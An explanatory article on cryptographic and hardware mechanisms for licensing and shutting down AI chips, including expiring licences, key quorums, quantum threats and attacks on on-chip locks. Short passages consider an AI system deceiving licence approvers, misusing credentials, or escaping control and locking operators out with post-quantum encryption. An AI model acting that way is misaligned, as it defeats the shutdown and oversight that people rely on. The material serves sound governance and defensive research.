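# Controlling and shutting down advanced computing systems with cryptographic keys, key escrow and quantum decryption

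## Keys as a means of stopping a machine

A cryptographic key is a long number that a computer needs for some operation on data, such as reading a scrambled file or signing a message. If a machine cannot start or keep running without such an operation, whoever holds the key can stop the machine by withholding the key. Nuclear weapons and mobile phones already have such locks. Researchers have recently proposed similar ones for AI models and for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run those models. The authoriser is the person or body that holds the private key and decides whether a system may keep running.

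Chips attract this attention because they are physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models, whereas a government or company can deny someone access to hardware. It also calls enforcement through the chip itself "highly speculative", and the idea has not advanced much since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and lists off-switches inside chips among those that still need research and development. Most of the AI controls described below therefore exist only as designs.

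### Ciphers and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If a sender encrypts a file with a 256-bit key, the recipient needs that key to read it, and to anyone else the file looks like random data. The sender and recipient both hold the key, so a thief can steal it from either.

Public-key encryption uses two linked keys. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

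A digital signature also uses such a pair. The owner computes a signature from the message with the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest public-key schemes, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, anyone can cube 16, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. A forger who wants to sign a different message needs the 7, and can find it by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. If a 600-digit number replaces 33, no ordinary computer can factor it in a useful amount of time.

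A chip that checks signatures needs only the public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes wiring this key into the circuit and leaving the private key with the authoriser, so an attacker who scans the chip cannot find the key used to sign permissions. The chip's copy of the public key still needs protection from alteration, because an attacker who replaced it with their own could sign permissions that the chip would accept. The paper also sketches a variant with symmetric keys, in which the chip does hold secrets. For this variant, it recommends giving each checking circuit a different key, so that an attacker who reads one cannot use it to unlock the others.

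A signature proves who issued a message and that nobody has changed it, but not that the message is new. A chip owner could therefore feed the same signed permission to a chip repeatedly. The usual fix is a nonce, a number used only once, which ties each permission to a single request.

### A command, a licence, an encrypted model

A stop command is a signed message that tells a running system to shut down. For example, an operator signs "chip 1042, halt" and sends it over the network. The chip runs until the message arrives, then checks the signature and switches off.

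An expiring licence makes stopping the default. The authoriser signs a permission for a limited time or amount of computation, and the chip stops when that runs out. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives the example of a licence for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles on one chip. A processor running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in a little under eight days, then stop until its owner obtained another licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likens the keys in such a scheme to "temporary passwords", and allows for a milder penalty of running the chip at reduced capacity. The scheme is known as offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to the authoriser. In the simplest version, the owner could apply for licences by email.

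Encryption can also lock the data instead of the chip. A company could store a trained model only in encrypted form, while a separate body holds the decryption key. The company would have to request the key each time the servers restart, and if the body refused, the servers could not read the model. This design has a weakness that the signature schemes lack, because the key or the decrypted model has to be on the machine for the model to run. Once the model is in memory, withholding the key has no effect until the next restart, and even then a dishonest operator may have kept a copy of the key or the decrypted model.

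### The dead man's switch

A stop command works only if it reaches the machine. That is easy to arrange in a company's own data centre, but somebody who wants to keep the chips running can prevent it by unplugging the network cable or putting the machine in a metal enclosure that blocks radio. Petrie rejects the "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

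Exporters already lose track of some chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Even with a working stop command, the exporter would not have known where to send it.

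Designers favour the dead man's switch, a control that stops the system when permission does not arrive. The name comes from the handle that a train driver must keep pressed for the train to move. An expiring licence works the same way. A smuggler who disconnects the chips from the network cuts off his own supply of licences, and the authoriser does not need to know where the chips are.

Licences that expire stop a machine only after a delay. A chip with a new eight-day licence can run for eight days even if the authoriser decides to stop it on the first afternoon, and longer if its owner has saved up unused licences, which Petrie lists among the likely attacks. Shorter licences reduce the delay but leave honest owners more exposed to a broken connection, so the 2025 design uses licences that last for days to give owners time to repair one. That is slow for a system that could do serious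 damage within an hour. A stop command may be worth having as well, for cases where the connection to the machine is open and nobody at the other end wants to close it.

Engineers classify such controls by whether the machine keeps running when the control breaks (fail-open) or stops (fail-closed). If the network goes down, a stop command fails open and a dead man's switch fails closed. Failing closed is the main attraction of the dead man's switch and also the main argument against it. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authoriser's private key would permanently disable the chips. Sastry and colleagues worry that malicious actors or a misaligned AI system could use a disabling mechanism against computers that people depend on, causing heavy financial losses and in some cases endangering people. They think remote enforcement may make sense only where the expected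 harm from AI is extremely high. Much of the disagreement is about whether a failure to stop is worse than a wrongful shutdown, and the answer will differ between a smuggled training cluster and a hospital's servers.

No design fails closed under every fault. If the private key leaks, a thief can sign unlimited licences, so the dead man's switch fails open.

### Custody of the keys

Key escrow means depositing a key, or a way to recover it, with a third party who may use it under stated conditions. It protects against loss of the key, but it can also give a government access. The standard cautionary example is the Clipper chip, a device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door to private data.

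A quorum, the number m of n key holders who must act together to use a key, protects against theft and misuse. Petrie suggests that two-thirds of the approved regulators might have to sign each licence. With nine regulators, a thief would need to steal six keys. But under a dead man's switch, any four of the nine could halt every chip by declining to sign, and the accidental loss of four keys would do the same. Since n − m + 1 holders are enough to stop the system, raising m makes forgery harder but shutdown easier. Sastry and colleagues describe a political version of this tradeoff, in which shared control over large training runs restrains lone actors but gives enormous power to every party with a veto.

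Authorisers will usually want to know what they are authorising. A chip can provide this information through attestation, a signed report on its identity and the software it is running. The chip signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public key. A chip needs no secret to check a licence, but it needs this private key to attest, and someone who extracted the key could forge that chip's reports. In the firmware design, a regulator could demand attestation that an owner has used up the old licences before issuing more.

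### The opponents

How strong these protections need to be depends on the attacker. A thief or smuggler wants working chips in bulk. Petrie treats a clandestine project with a billion dollars and serious hardware expertise as the main case, and aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The large number helps the defender, because an attack that takes a week in the laboratory for each chip is of little use to a smuggler.

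A state that owns the hardware has more time and better tools, including ion beams that can rewire individual circuits. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one by one, and that a back door inserted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger because it would spread across a whole production run. For states, Ansari would settle for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces for inspectors to find. This is a weaker standard than preventing tampering, and it requires inspectors to have access to the hardware.

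An insider works for the authoriser or the manufacturer. Petrie considers an employee of a chip maker who introduces a back door into the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. Checking signatures doesn't catch bad firmware that the manufacturer has signed with its genuine key. It also fails if someone at the regulator leaks the key that signs licences, which is the argument for requiring a quorum of signers.

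An AI system acting against its operators fits badly into the existing threat models. The threat actors in the 2025 off-switch design are non-state groups and states, and Ansari's three tiers are commercial firms, non-state groups and states. An AI system could attack through software and networks, deceive the people who approve licences, or misuse credentials that its operators gave it for ordinary work, but it is unlikely to put a chip under an ion beam. It therefore resembles an insider far more than a smuggler. Physically hardening the chip would do little against such a system if licences renew automatically on a server it can reach.

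### Two precedents

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It guards against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured US troops, and allies, according to lecture slides by Bellovin (2004). Allies were the original motivation, because the United States kept weapons on their soil and did not want physical possession to be enough to use them. The links require several authorised people to act together, and Sastry and colleagues cite them as a precedent for shared control over risky training runs.

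Exported AI chips resemble code-locked weapons in that both are in someone else's hands and are useless without a code from their country of origin. But a weapon sits idle and may never need its code, whereas a data centre runs around the clock and needs permission repeatedly, so any unreliability in the licensing immediately causes lost work.

A phone's activation lock guards against much weaker opponents, street thieves and the dealers they sell to. Apple's *Activation Lock security* describes how an iPhone requests an activation certificate from an Apple server during set-up. If the lock is on, the phone prompts for the account details of the person who locked it, and set-up cannot continue without a valid certificate. The check happens at activation, so a phone that has passed it does not need a new licence every week.

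Apple introduced the lock in 2013, but for years it did not keep stolen phones out of use. London's Metropolitan Police estimated that 78% of stolen devices later connected to overseas networks, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) to a parliamentary committee describes ways around the lock that don't require breaking any cryptography. Thieves phish for the owner's account details, send aggressive messages asking the owner to remove the phone from the account, or strip the phone for parts, which can together be worth more than the whole phone.

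By mid-2026, according to LBC's *'You need to give up'*, the Metropolitan Police commissioner was saying that thieves got 20% or less of stolen devices reactivated after Apple's latest security upgrades, down from about 80%. He blamed the earlier rate on security flaws. The size of the drop is uncertain, because these are police figures from media appearances and it is unclear whether both percentages cover the same makes of phone. If the figures are roughly right, the lock had the correct basic design for more than a decade before it worked well.

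### Three roles for quantum computing

Quantum computing bears on this subject in three ways that people often confuse. The first is as a threat to the keys. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography now in use, and none is known to exist. Such a machine could run Shor's algorithm to work out a private key from the public one, the equivalent of splitting 33 into 3 × 11 in the toy example. Because every licensed chip carries the public key, the machine's owner could then sign their own licences. Petrie would hedge by mixing several designs in each chip. Some would use post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and which cryptographers believe resists quantum attack, and others would use symmetric keys.

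If an AI system escaped control and locked its operators out of the servers it runs on, a government might try to regain access by using a quantum computer to break the system's encryption. This would fail if the system had protected itself with post-quantum cryptography.

An ordinary decryption key is a string of bits, so a borrower can keep a copy even after a brief loan. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. Secure key leasing uses this property to make keys revocable by lending a key made of quantum states, whose return or deletion the borrower can prove. This involves no code-breaking. The borrower needs equipment that can store and handle those states, which is a different engineering problem from building a computer that breaks codes. "Quantum decryption" could refer to either using a leased key or breaking encryption, which probably causes much of the confusion.

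## How an expiring licence stops a chip

Offline licensing depends on a usage allowance, a number stored inside the chip. Each licence adds to the allowance, which falls as the chip does computation, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. To use the chip, its owner must carry messages between it and the authoriser.

### From nonce to halt

Suppose chip 1042 has just powered on with an allowance of 0. It draws a random number, say 7319, and outputs it as its nonce. The owner sends this number to the authoriser, who checks whether the owner may keep using the chip. If so, the authoriser signs a short message, "nonce 7319, add 1,000 operations", and returns it. The chip checks the signature with the public key and compares the nonce in the message with the one it issued. If both are right, the allowance rises to 1,000. After 400 operations it falls to 600. A second licence for a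 new nonce would raise it to 1,600. Without one, the chip performs 600 more operations and halts.

Reusing the old licence does nothing, because the chip now requires a different nonce. This works only if nonces practically never repeat. Petrie makes them 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> values. A million chips, each with a thousand checking circuits that take two licences a day, would use 3.65 trillion nonces in five years. (Petrie's total is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The chance that a new nonce matches any of those is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>.

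Petrie gives four rules for the allowance:

1. It starts at 0 when the chip powers on.
2. It rises by a specified amount when the chip receives a valid licence.
3. It falls by one for each authorised operation.
4. When it reaches 0, the lock halts the part of the chip that it controls.

A chip's allowance resets to 0 when the power goes off, so there is no stored value for an attacker to rewrite. This also makes smuggling harder, because a chip has to be unplugged for shipping and arrives with no allowance. Honest owners also lose their allowance whenever they restart a machine. If a data centre loses power and its network connection together, its chips restart unable to compute or request a licence, even if they had six days of allowance left before the power cut.

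A random nonce also does not show which chip produced it. Petrie's main design keeps no secrets on the chip, so the chip cannot sign the nonce to prove its origin. Someone holding smuggled chips could pass their nonces to a friendly data centre, which would submit them as its own. The authoriser could limit this by counting, so that a customer with 1,000 registered chips never gets more than 1,000 chips' worth of licences. Counting alone would not let the authoriser cut off particular chips. One of Petrie's alternatives would, because it builds the nonce from a fixed identity number and a counter, and a licence for that nonce works only in the circuit with that number.

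The messages are small. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kB of output, which an owner could carry out of a disconnected data centre on a storage device. Security staff at such a site may still object to any regular outgoing data that they cannot interpret, because stolen information would be easy to hide in random-looking numbers.

### A version in firmware

The protocol above needs new circuits in the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips it has already sold. This version doesn't use a nonce. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a number of clock cycles and a serial number. The owner can load several licences in advance.

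When the chip starts up, or when its current allowance of cycles runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. The licence's identity number must match the chip's, its serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, its allowance must be plausible (not negative, for example) and its signature must be the regulator's. If the licence passes these checks, the chip records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts work. If the chip finds no valid licence, it sends an error message and does no computation.

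Stopping a chip with an expiring licence depends on three hardware features. One is firmware verification, which makes the chip check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before booting. Without that check, an owner could load firmware with the licensing removed, or replace the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware file.

Rollback protection prevents the chip from running genuine but outdated firmware. A version from before the licensing scheme would still pass signature verification, so the chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and rejects anything below it. But if the manufacturer ever signs a version above that minimum with a flaw in the licensing, an owner who has not yet moved past that version can install it and stay on it indefinitely.

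The third feature is secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and cannot be rewritten by the owner. It holds the chip's identity number and the record of used licences. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could copy its contents, use a licence, and then write the old contents back so that the licence looked unused. Petrie suggests eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but never restore.

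A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence uses up one fuse and the chip has 100 to spare, each licence must last at least 18 days to cover a five-year life. Licences must last longer if the chip restarts often, because the unused part of a licence is lost at every power-off. For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie proposes the nonce protocol, in which the chip sends a fresh request containing random data each time it boots and needs no record of past licences.

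Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, seems to have all three features. Petrie relies on a product brief in which Nvidia says a separate security device checks the H100's firmware before the chip boots, with rollback protection. The secure memory is inferred from the rollback protection, which has to store its version number somewhere. It is unknown how much of that memory is free. According to Ansari, the H100 also has keys fused into it at manufacture and can produce attestation reports, which would help a regulator confirm that an owner has installed the new firmware.

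Less information is available about newer chips. Ansari's review of April 2026 still treats the H100 as the most relevant chip for governance, even though Nvidia has released two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Later chips have probably kept firmware verification and rollback protection, because these serve the manufacturer's own interests, but it is unclear whether they have more spare fuses. Ansari also notes that the H100's protected mode does not extend across several chips at once, and that Nvidia has indicated it will add this in a later generation. That feature is needed to prove what a whole cluster is doing, but not to license chips one at a time.

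Petrie concedes that the firmware version is open to physical attack. Someone with the right equipment could make the meter undercount by tampering with the clock wires, or could disable the halting mechanism. The main protection is again the difficulty of repeating such an attack on thousands of chips, which would deter a smuggler more than a government with its own chip laboratories.

In 2024 Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months, with deployment possible within a year. The estimate covers the engineering and assumes a manufacturer wants to do the work. Ansari's 2026 review cites an assessment that no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms exist.

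### What the meter counts

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed licensing for AI chips in early 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses their list of things a chip could meter, which includes elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations and data moved. The authoriser limits whichever of these the chip meters.

A time limit is the easiest kind to write into a regulation, but measuring time requires a clock that the owner cannot slow or stop. Petrie's firmware version therefore counts clock cycles, which every chip already tracks and which stay close to running time. A chip also has several clocks, so it can compare them and discard the remaining allowance if they disagree. An owner can still make the licence last twice as long by running the chip at half speed. The owner gets no extra computation this way, but the authoriser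 cannot be sure when the chip will stop.

A licence that expires after a set number of arithmetic operations limits the work directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes limits of this kind, so that a training run above a certain size cannot finish without renewed permission. They fit laws such as the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But an idle chip uses none of its allowance, so somebody planning a forbidden training run could obtain licences, leave the chips switched on and idle for months, and still have the full allowance at the start of the run. The designer must also decide which operations to count. Chips have separate units for floating-point and integer arithmetic, and both can multiply the large matrices used in AI, so if only one were metered, users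 would move the work to the other.

The amount of data moved is a more selective measure. A chip exchanges model parameters and training data with its own memory, and it exchanges data with other chips when a model is trained or run across many of them. A meter on the links between chips could restrict only large clusters, without affecting a small laboratory's single-chip jobs. Its weakness is that programmers can rewrite training software to send less data between chips.

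Clock cycles look like the best of these quantities to count for a simple on-off control, since the authoriser mainly wants to know when the chip will stop. Limits on training would require counting operations or link traffic. The H100 already records most of these quantities, but Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for a lock, because engineers built them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

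In RAND's version, a chip with no allowance left drops to 1% of its computing performance. This would let an honest owner keep a system responsive while sorting out a late licence, but 10,000 unlicensed chips could still do roughly the work of 100 licensed ones. Ansari compares the scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip. The comparison suggests that businesses will accept licensed hardware, but offers little evidence of how well the lock would resist determined attackers.

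### Limiting the network instead

RAND also proposed a "fixed set", which leaves each chip running but limits which other chips it can work with. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The manufacturer would assemble chips into a group, or pod, in which they communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari mentions a suggested limit of 1 gigabyte a second, from a US government request for comment.

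The aim is to let companies export small clusters, or products with powerful chips such as games consoles, while preventing buyers from combining them into a supercomputer. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro criticises both of RAND's proposals but considers this one much narrower and less controversial.

A pod would check itself for changed firmware or added chips and disable itself if it found any. This would make repairs awkward, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement would count as an added chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an alternative in which each chip has a cryptographic identity, verifies its neighbours before exchanging data and connects to no more than a permitted number of chips. A regulator can change that limit. Another possibility is to encrypt everything that leaves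 a chip and provide decryption keys only for approved connections. The H100 has encryption hardware for its link to the host computer, but would probably also need it on the faster links between chips.

Both versions are vulnerable to training methods that need little communication. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 20 gigabytes, which takes 20 seconds to send over a single link at 1 gigabyte a second. That delay would slow training severely if it came after every step, but it would be tolerable if the pods worked separately for an hour between exchanges. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to this size across continents over ordinary internet connections. Attackers might also tamper with a few chips and use them as a bridge between pods, whereas a per-chip licence would require them to defeat the lock on every chip.

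With a fixed set, the authoriser also cannot change its decision later. Once a pod has left the country, it keeps working for as long as the hardware lasts. An adjustable cap could be lowered, but if the lower cap arrives as a message, the owner can block it, just as they could block a stop command. To be dependable, the permission to connect would have to expire too, which would make it another form of licence.

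### How long a licence should last

Castro gives an example that is useful for working through the timing. Nvidia sells 10,000 chips to a company in India, which later resells them to a Chinese firm. If the Indian company stops applying for licences, the chips go dark without anyone having to notice the sale. If it keeps applying as though nothing had happened, the time from diversion to shutdown is limited by

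time to stop ≤ detection time + decision time + unspent allowance.

With seven-day licences, the unspent allowance on 10,000 chips comes to at most 70,000 chip-days (one chip running for one day). If renewals were spread evenly over the week, the average would be half that. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the rated speed of an H100 for AI work, 70,000 chip-days is about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 60% of the EU's threshold. Chips run well below their rated speed in real training, but this would still leave the wrong people with a substantial amount of computing after the decision to stop.

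Shorter licences reduce the computing that diverted chips can do before they stop, but often only modestly. Suppose 10,000 chips with seven-day licences are diverted, and it takes 30 days to discover the diversion and three to decide what to do. The chips can run for up to 40 days, or 400,000 chip-days. One-day licences would cut that by 15%, to 340,000. Keeping the seven-day licences but discovering the diversion in 15 days would cut it to 250,000. Licence length is the largest factor only when detection is fast, as it might be when a data centre's own operator reports a theft or an AI system behaving dangerously.

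The same number also determines how long an honest owner can operate without the authoriser. The figures in the table apply to chips that stay powered on, work continuously and never hold more than one licence's allowance.

| Licence length | Most use left on 10,000 chips | Longest outage a chip can survive | Licences per chip over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 417 chip-days | 1 hour | 43,800 |
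| 1 day | 10,000 chip-days | 1 day | 1,825 |
| 7 days | 70,000 chip-days | 7 days | 261 |
| 30 days | 300,000 chip-days | 30 days | 61 |

The outage figures are for the best case, in which the connection fails just after a renewal. An owner who waits until the last moment to renew has no reserve. If everyone did so with seven-day licences, an outage at the authoriser would stop half of all chips within three and a half days. The remedy is to renew early. A chip that starts with seven days of allowance and gets one more each day always has between six and seven days left. An honest owner then has at least six days to restore the connection, and a thief still gets no more than seven days of use.

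Petrie's 2025 design uses licences that last several days, with satellite links or couriers as a fallback. That length seems about right for exported chips, where detection will probably take weeks anyway. Hourly licences would make sense only for a few very large clusters with several independent connections and staff on duty all night. The authoriser could also set different terms for different work, since *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) allows licences for particular activities, such as a single training run, as well as for general use.

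Very short licences also make human review impractical. A million chips on hourly licences would need about 278 approvals a second, so renewal would have to be automatic, and a regulator who wanted to stop a chip would have to intervene before the next renewal. With monthly licences, a person could review each application from a large customer, and the chips would stop if nobody approved it. A shorter licence therefore stops a chip sooner once someone orders the stop, but makes it less likely that a person has considered whether the chip should be running.

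### Finding out about misuse

Detection took the longest in the example, and the licence itself does little to speed it up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes relying on a registry of who owns which chip, random inspections and intelligence agencies, which might spot an unexplained building with a large power supply. Chips might also have to report their approximate location, as some legislators now want.

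Random inspection works well against an owner who diverts chips in bulk. If a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly sold 10,000, an inspector who asks to see 44 chips chosen at random has a 99% chance of picking at least one that is missing. Inspection works less well against a company that keeps every chip in place until the inspectors have left, as the smuggler with the data centre in Malaysia did. To catch such a company, inspectors would have to return without notice.

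Finding misuse by the registered owner is harder still. A company that trains a prohibited model on its own licensed chips passes every check on location and custody. A meter shows how much computing the chips have done, and a large total might prompt questions, but it does not show what the computing was for. To act on this kind of misuse, the authoriser needs other information, such as software attestation, audits or a report from an employee.

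### Saved licences

The table's limits fail if owners can save up licences. This is easy in the firmware version, because licences are files that a chip uses one after another. An owner with ten spare seven-day licences for each of 10,000 chips has 700,000 chip-days in reserve. The attestation check that Petrie proposes keeps this reserve small only if the regulator issues few licences at a time, which removes the convenience of loading them in advance.

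The nonce protocol prevents an owner from saving licences as files, because each licence matches a number that the chip is currently waiting for. The owner could still build up permission on the chip by repeating the exchange, since none of the four rules sets a maximum. Ten exchanges in an afternoon would give the chip ten weeks of permission. The authoriser can refuse such a run of requests, or the designer could cap the counter. Any permission built up this way disappears when the chip loses power, so a smuggler could not ship it abroad with the chip.

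Honest owners have good reason to want a reserve, because a stored licence would let a data centre recover from a power cut while its network was still down. Under any design, this reserve looks the same as a smuggler's, so the authoriser has to decide how much to allow, and should count all of it as unused allowance when estimating how long a shutdown would take.

### Chips without the lock

The importance of older chips without a lock depends on what the lock is for. A government that only wants its exported chips to stop working after a theft can ignore unlocked chips elsewhere. But if the lock is meant to enforce a rule on everyone, people can evade the rule by using unlocked chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses evasion by secretly manufacturing chips without the mechanism and by buying up legal chips that predate it.

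The stock of unlocked chips will be large. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware locks would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Petrie cites Emberson and Owen, who found that the total computing power of Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months. If that rate held while engineers developed the lock, the unlocked stock would be about 3.5 times its present size after 18 months and 28 times after four years. If every new chip then had a lock, continued growth would reduce the unlocked share of computing power to a half after 10 months and a sixteenth after 40, though most of the old chips would still exist. These figures are extrapolations. Slower growth would mean a smaller unlocked stock when locked chips were introduced, but also a slower decline in its share.

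Older chips lose their usefulness fastest for training the most advanced models. The computing power used to train these models has doubled about every six months, according to figures Ansari cites. If that continues, a cluster just large enough to train a leading model today would have only a sixteenth of the computing power needed to train one in two years, and less than half a percent in four. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so an old cluster that could not train a dangerous model when the lock took effect might be able to do so later. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Petrie's calculations assume that a chip is used for five years, but people who could not get unlocked replacements would have reason to keep using theirs for longer.

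The best argument for the firmware version, despite its weaknesses, is that it is the only version that could reach chips already in use. Petrie suggests requiring owners by law to install it, or making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would work on large cloud companies, but not on owners of chips already smuggled, who have no warranty to lose and will not install an update that disables their hardware.

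The lock could also drive buyers away. Castro argues that foreign customers would distrust chips that the US government could turn off, and that China already has a stock of chips and is developing its own supply. If enough buyers switched to other manufacturers, requiring the lock would reduce the share of the world's chips that carry it. Castro does not estimate how many would switch. Petrie instead expects the lock to add buyers, because governments would let manufacturers sell locked chips to customers who cannot legally buy any today.

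## Protecting the lock inside the chip

An expiring licence matters only if the chip cannot run without one, and whoever has the chip may want to run it anyway. Most hardware security protects a device's owner from other people, such as a thief trying to extract the secrets on a bank card. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that with a lock on an AI chip, the attacker may be the user. Nvidia designed the H100's security features to protect customers' data from one another on a shared cloud server. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

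### The owner as opponent

A chip's owner can open the case, attach instruments to the board and, with laboratory equipment, examine the circuits, whereas a remote hacker can only send the chip messages. If an attempt to break the lock fails, the owner can try again for as long as the chip is worth using. Owning many chips helps even more. Someone with 10,000 chips can ruin 100 while learning and still have 99% left, and a method that works on one chip will probably work on the rest.

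Advances in technology are helping both attackers and defenders. Electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and ion beams, which can alter them, are getting cheaper, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms*. Circuits are also shrinking and gaining more layers, which makes it harder for attackers to find a particular security feature and for inspectors to find an alteration. The quick turnover of AI chips may favour defenders, because attackers have to start again if a new generation arrives every two years with the known weaknesses repaired.

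An owner that doesn't mind being caught can use many more people to break the lock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compares a company that has to hide its tampering with a state that openly breaks a treaty. The company can involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might report it, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The state could assign thousands of engineers and would have no reason to fear inspectors. An owner escaping a licensing scheme may have to unlock thousands of chips, which helps the designer somewhat, whereas a thief who wants an AI model's secrets may need to break into only one.

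### Thousands of locks on one chip

A licence lock in firmware depends on very few checks, mainly the signature check when the chip starts up. Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with physical access can sometimes cause an electrical fault that makes this check pass when it should fail. Designers can make the chip repeat the check or watch for faults, but an attacker who gets past the check controls the whole chip.

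Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of security blocks. Each block is a small circuit with its own random numbers, signature check and allowance, and it also does a simple job that the chip needs. One block might do additions, while another might send a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. A block without an allowance stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations come out wrong. An attacker can't simply cut the blocks out, because the chip would still lose the work they do. Petrie would also place the security transistors right beside the working ones, so that a clumsy edit damages both.

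The blocks would be tiny. Petrie takes the size of the signature circuit from a published design of about 9,000 gates, the basic circuits of digital logic. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. The random number generator adds about 70 more. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of them, or 0.5%.

If each block needed one successful edit, unlocking 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would take ten million edits. At one hour per edit, a hundred machines running day and night would need more than 11 years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. Petrie adds that the most common ion-beam tools can't resolve features as small as those on current AI chips.

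Petrie hopes the lock can withstand both the secret billion-dollar project and a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. Such a state might also have had people involved in designing or making the chip, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

This is still a design on paper. Petrie estimates the circuit sizes from other people's published work and reports no prototype. Ansari thinks the 40,000-transistor budget looks tight. Experience with bank cards and payment terminals shows that detecting induced faults and resisting side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a circuit's secrets from its power use or radio emissions, takes extra chip area.

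That objection seems only partly right. A block that checks signatures with a public key has no secret to leak, so side channels mainly threaten variants that store a secret. The chip also has room for larger blocks. If protection against faults tripled their size, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 would take up 0.15%. Ansari's other complaint, that the blocks lie exposed all over the chip with no hardened boundary around them, is harder to answer.

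The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis. It describes a module that checks a 64-byte stop command and then disables or slows the chip. The module takes up less than a millionth of the area of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Checking a command takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A millionth of an H100 would be roughly 80,000 transistors, so the result is consistent with Petrie's estimate.

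However, it is student work and tested circuit descriptions rather than finished chips. The module also differs from Petrie's blocks in ways that could help an owner defeat it. It is a single module, waits for a stop command that the owner could block, and stores a secret key that a laboratory might be able to read.

### A flaw that every block shares

Computer security usually favors the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that embedded blocks reverse this advantage, because the attacker has to beat all of them. If an attacker has a 0.99 probability of beating each block, independently of the others, the probability of beating all 1,000 is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.00004. An attacker with 10,000 such chips would expect to unlock fewer than one.

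But the blocks are copies of each other, so any design mistake in the circuit is in every block, and a method that exploits it will open every block on every chip. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A 1% chance of such a mistake is more than 200 times the chance of defeating 1,000 blocks separately, and adding more blocks does not reduce that 1%.

| Blocks on the chip | Chance that all fall if failures are independent | The same, with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
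|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.004% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 1% |

The calculation also assumes that one surviving lock makes the chip useless. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must circumvent every block and in another that they must disable the majority, which is much easier. An attacker with a 0.99 chance of defeating the lock on each of 1,000 blocks would leave about ten locks working on average. The attack would still succeed if the owner could run software that avoids the parts of the chip those locks control. If the owner can tolerate up to 20 locked blocks, the attack produces a usable chip more than 99% of the time.

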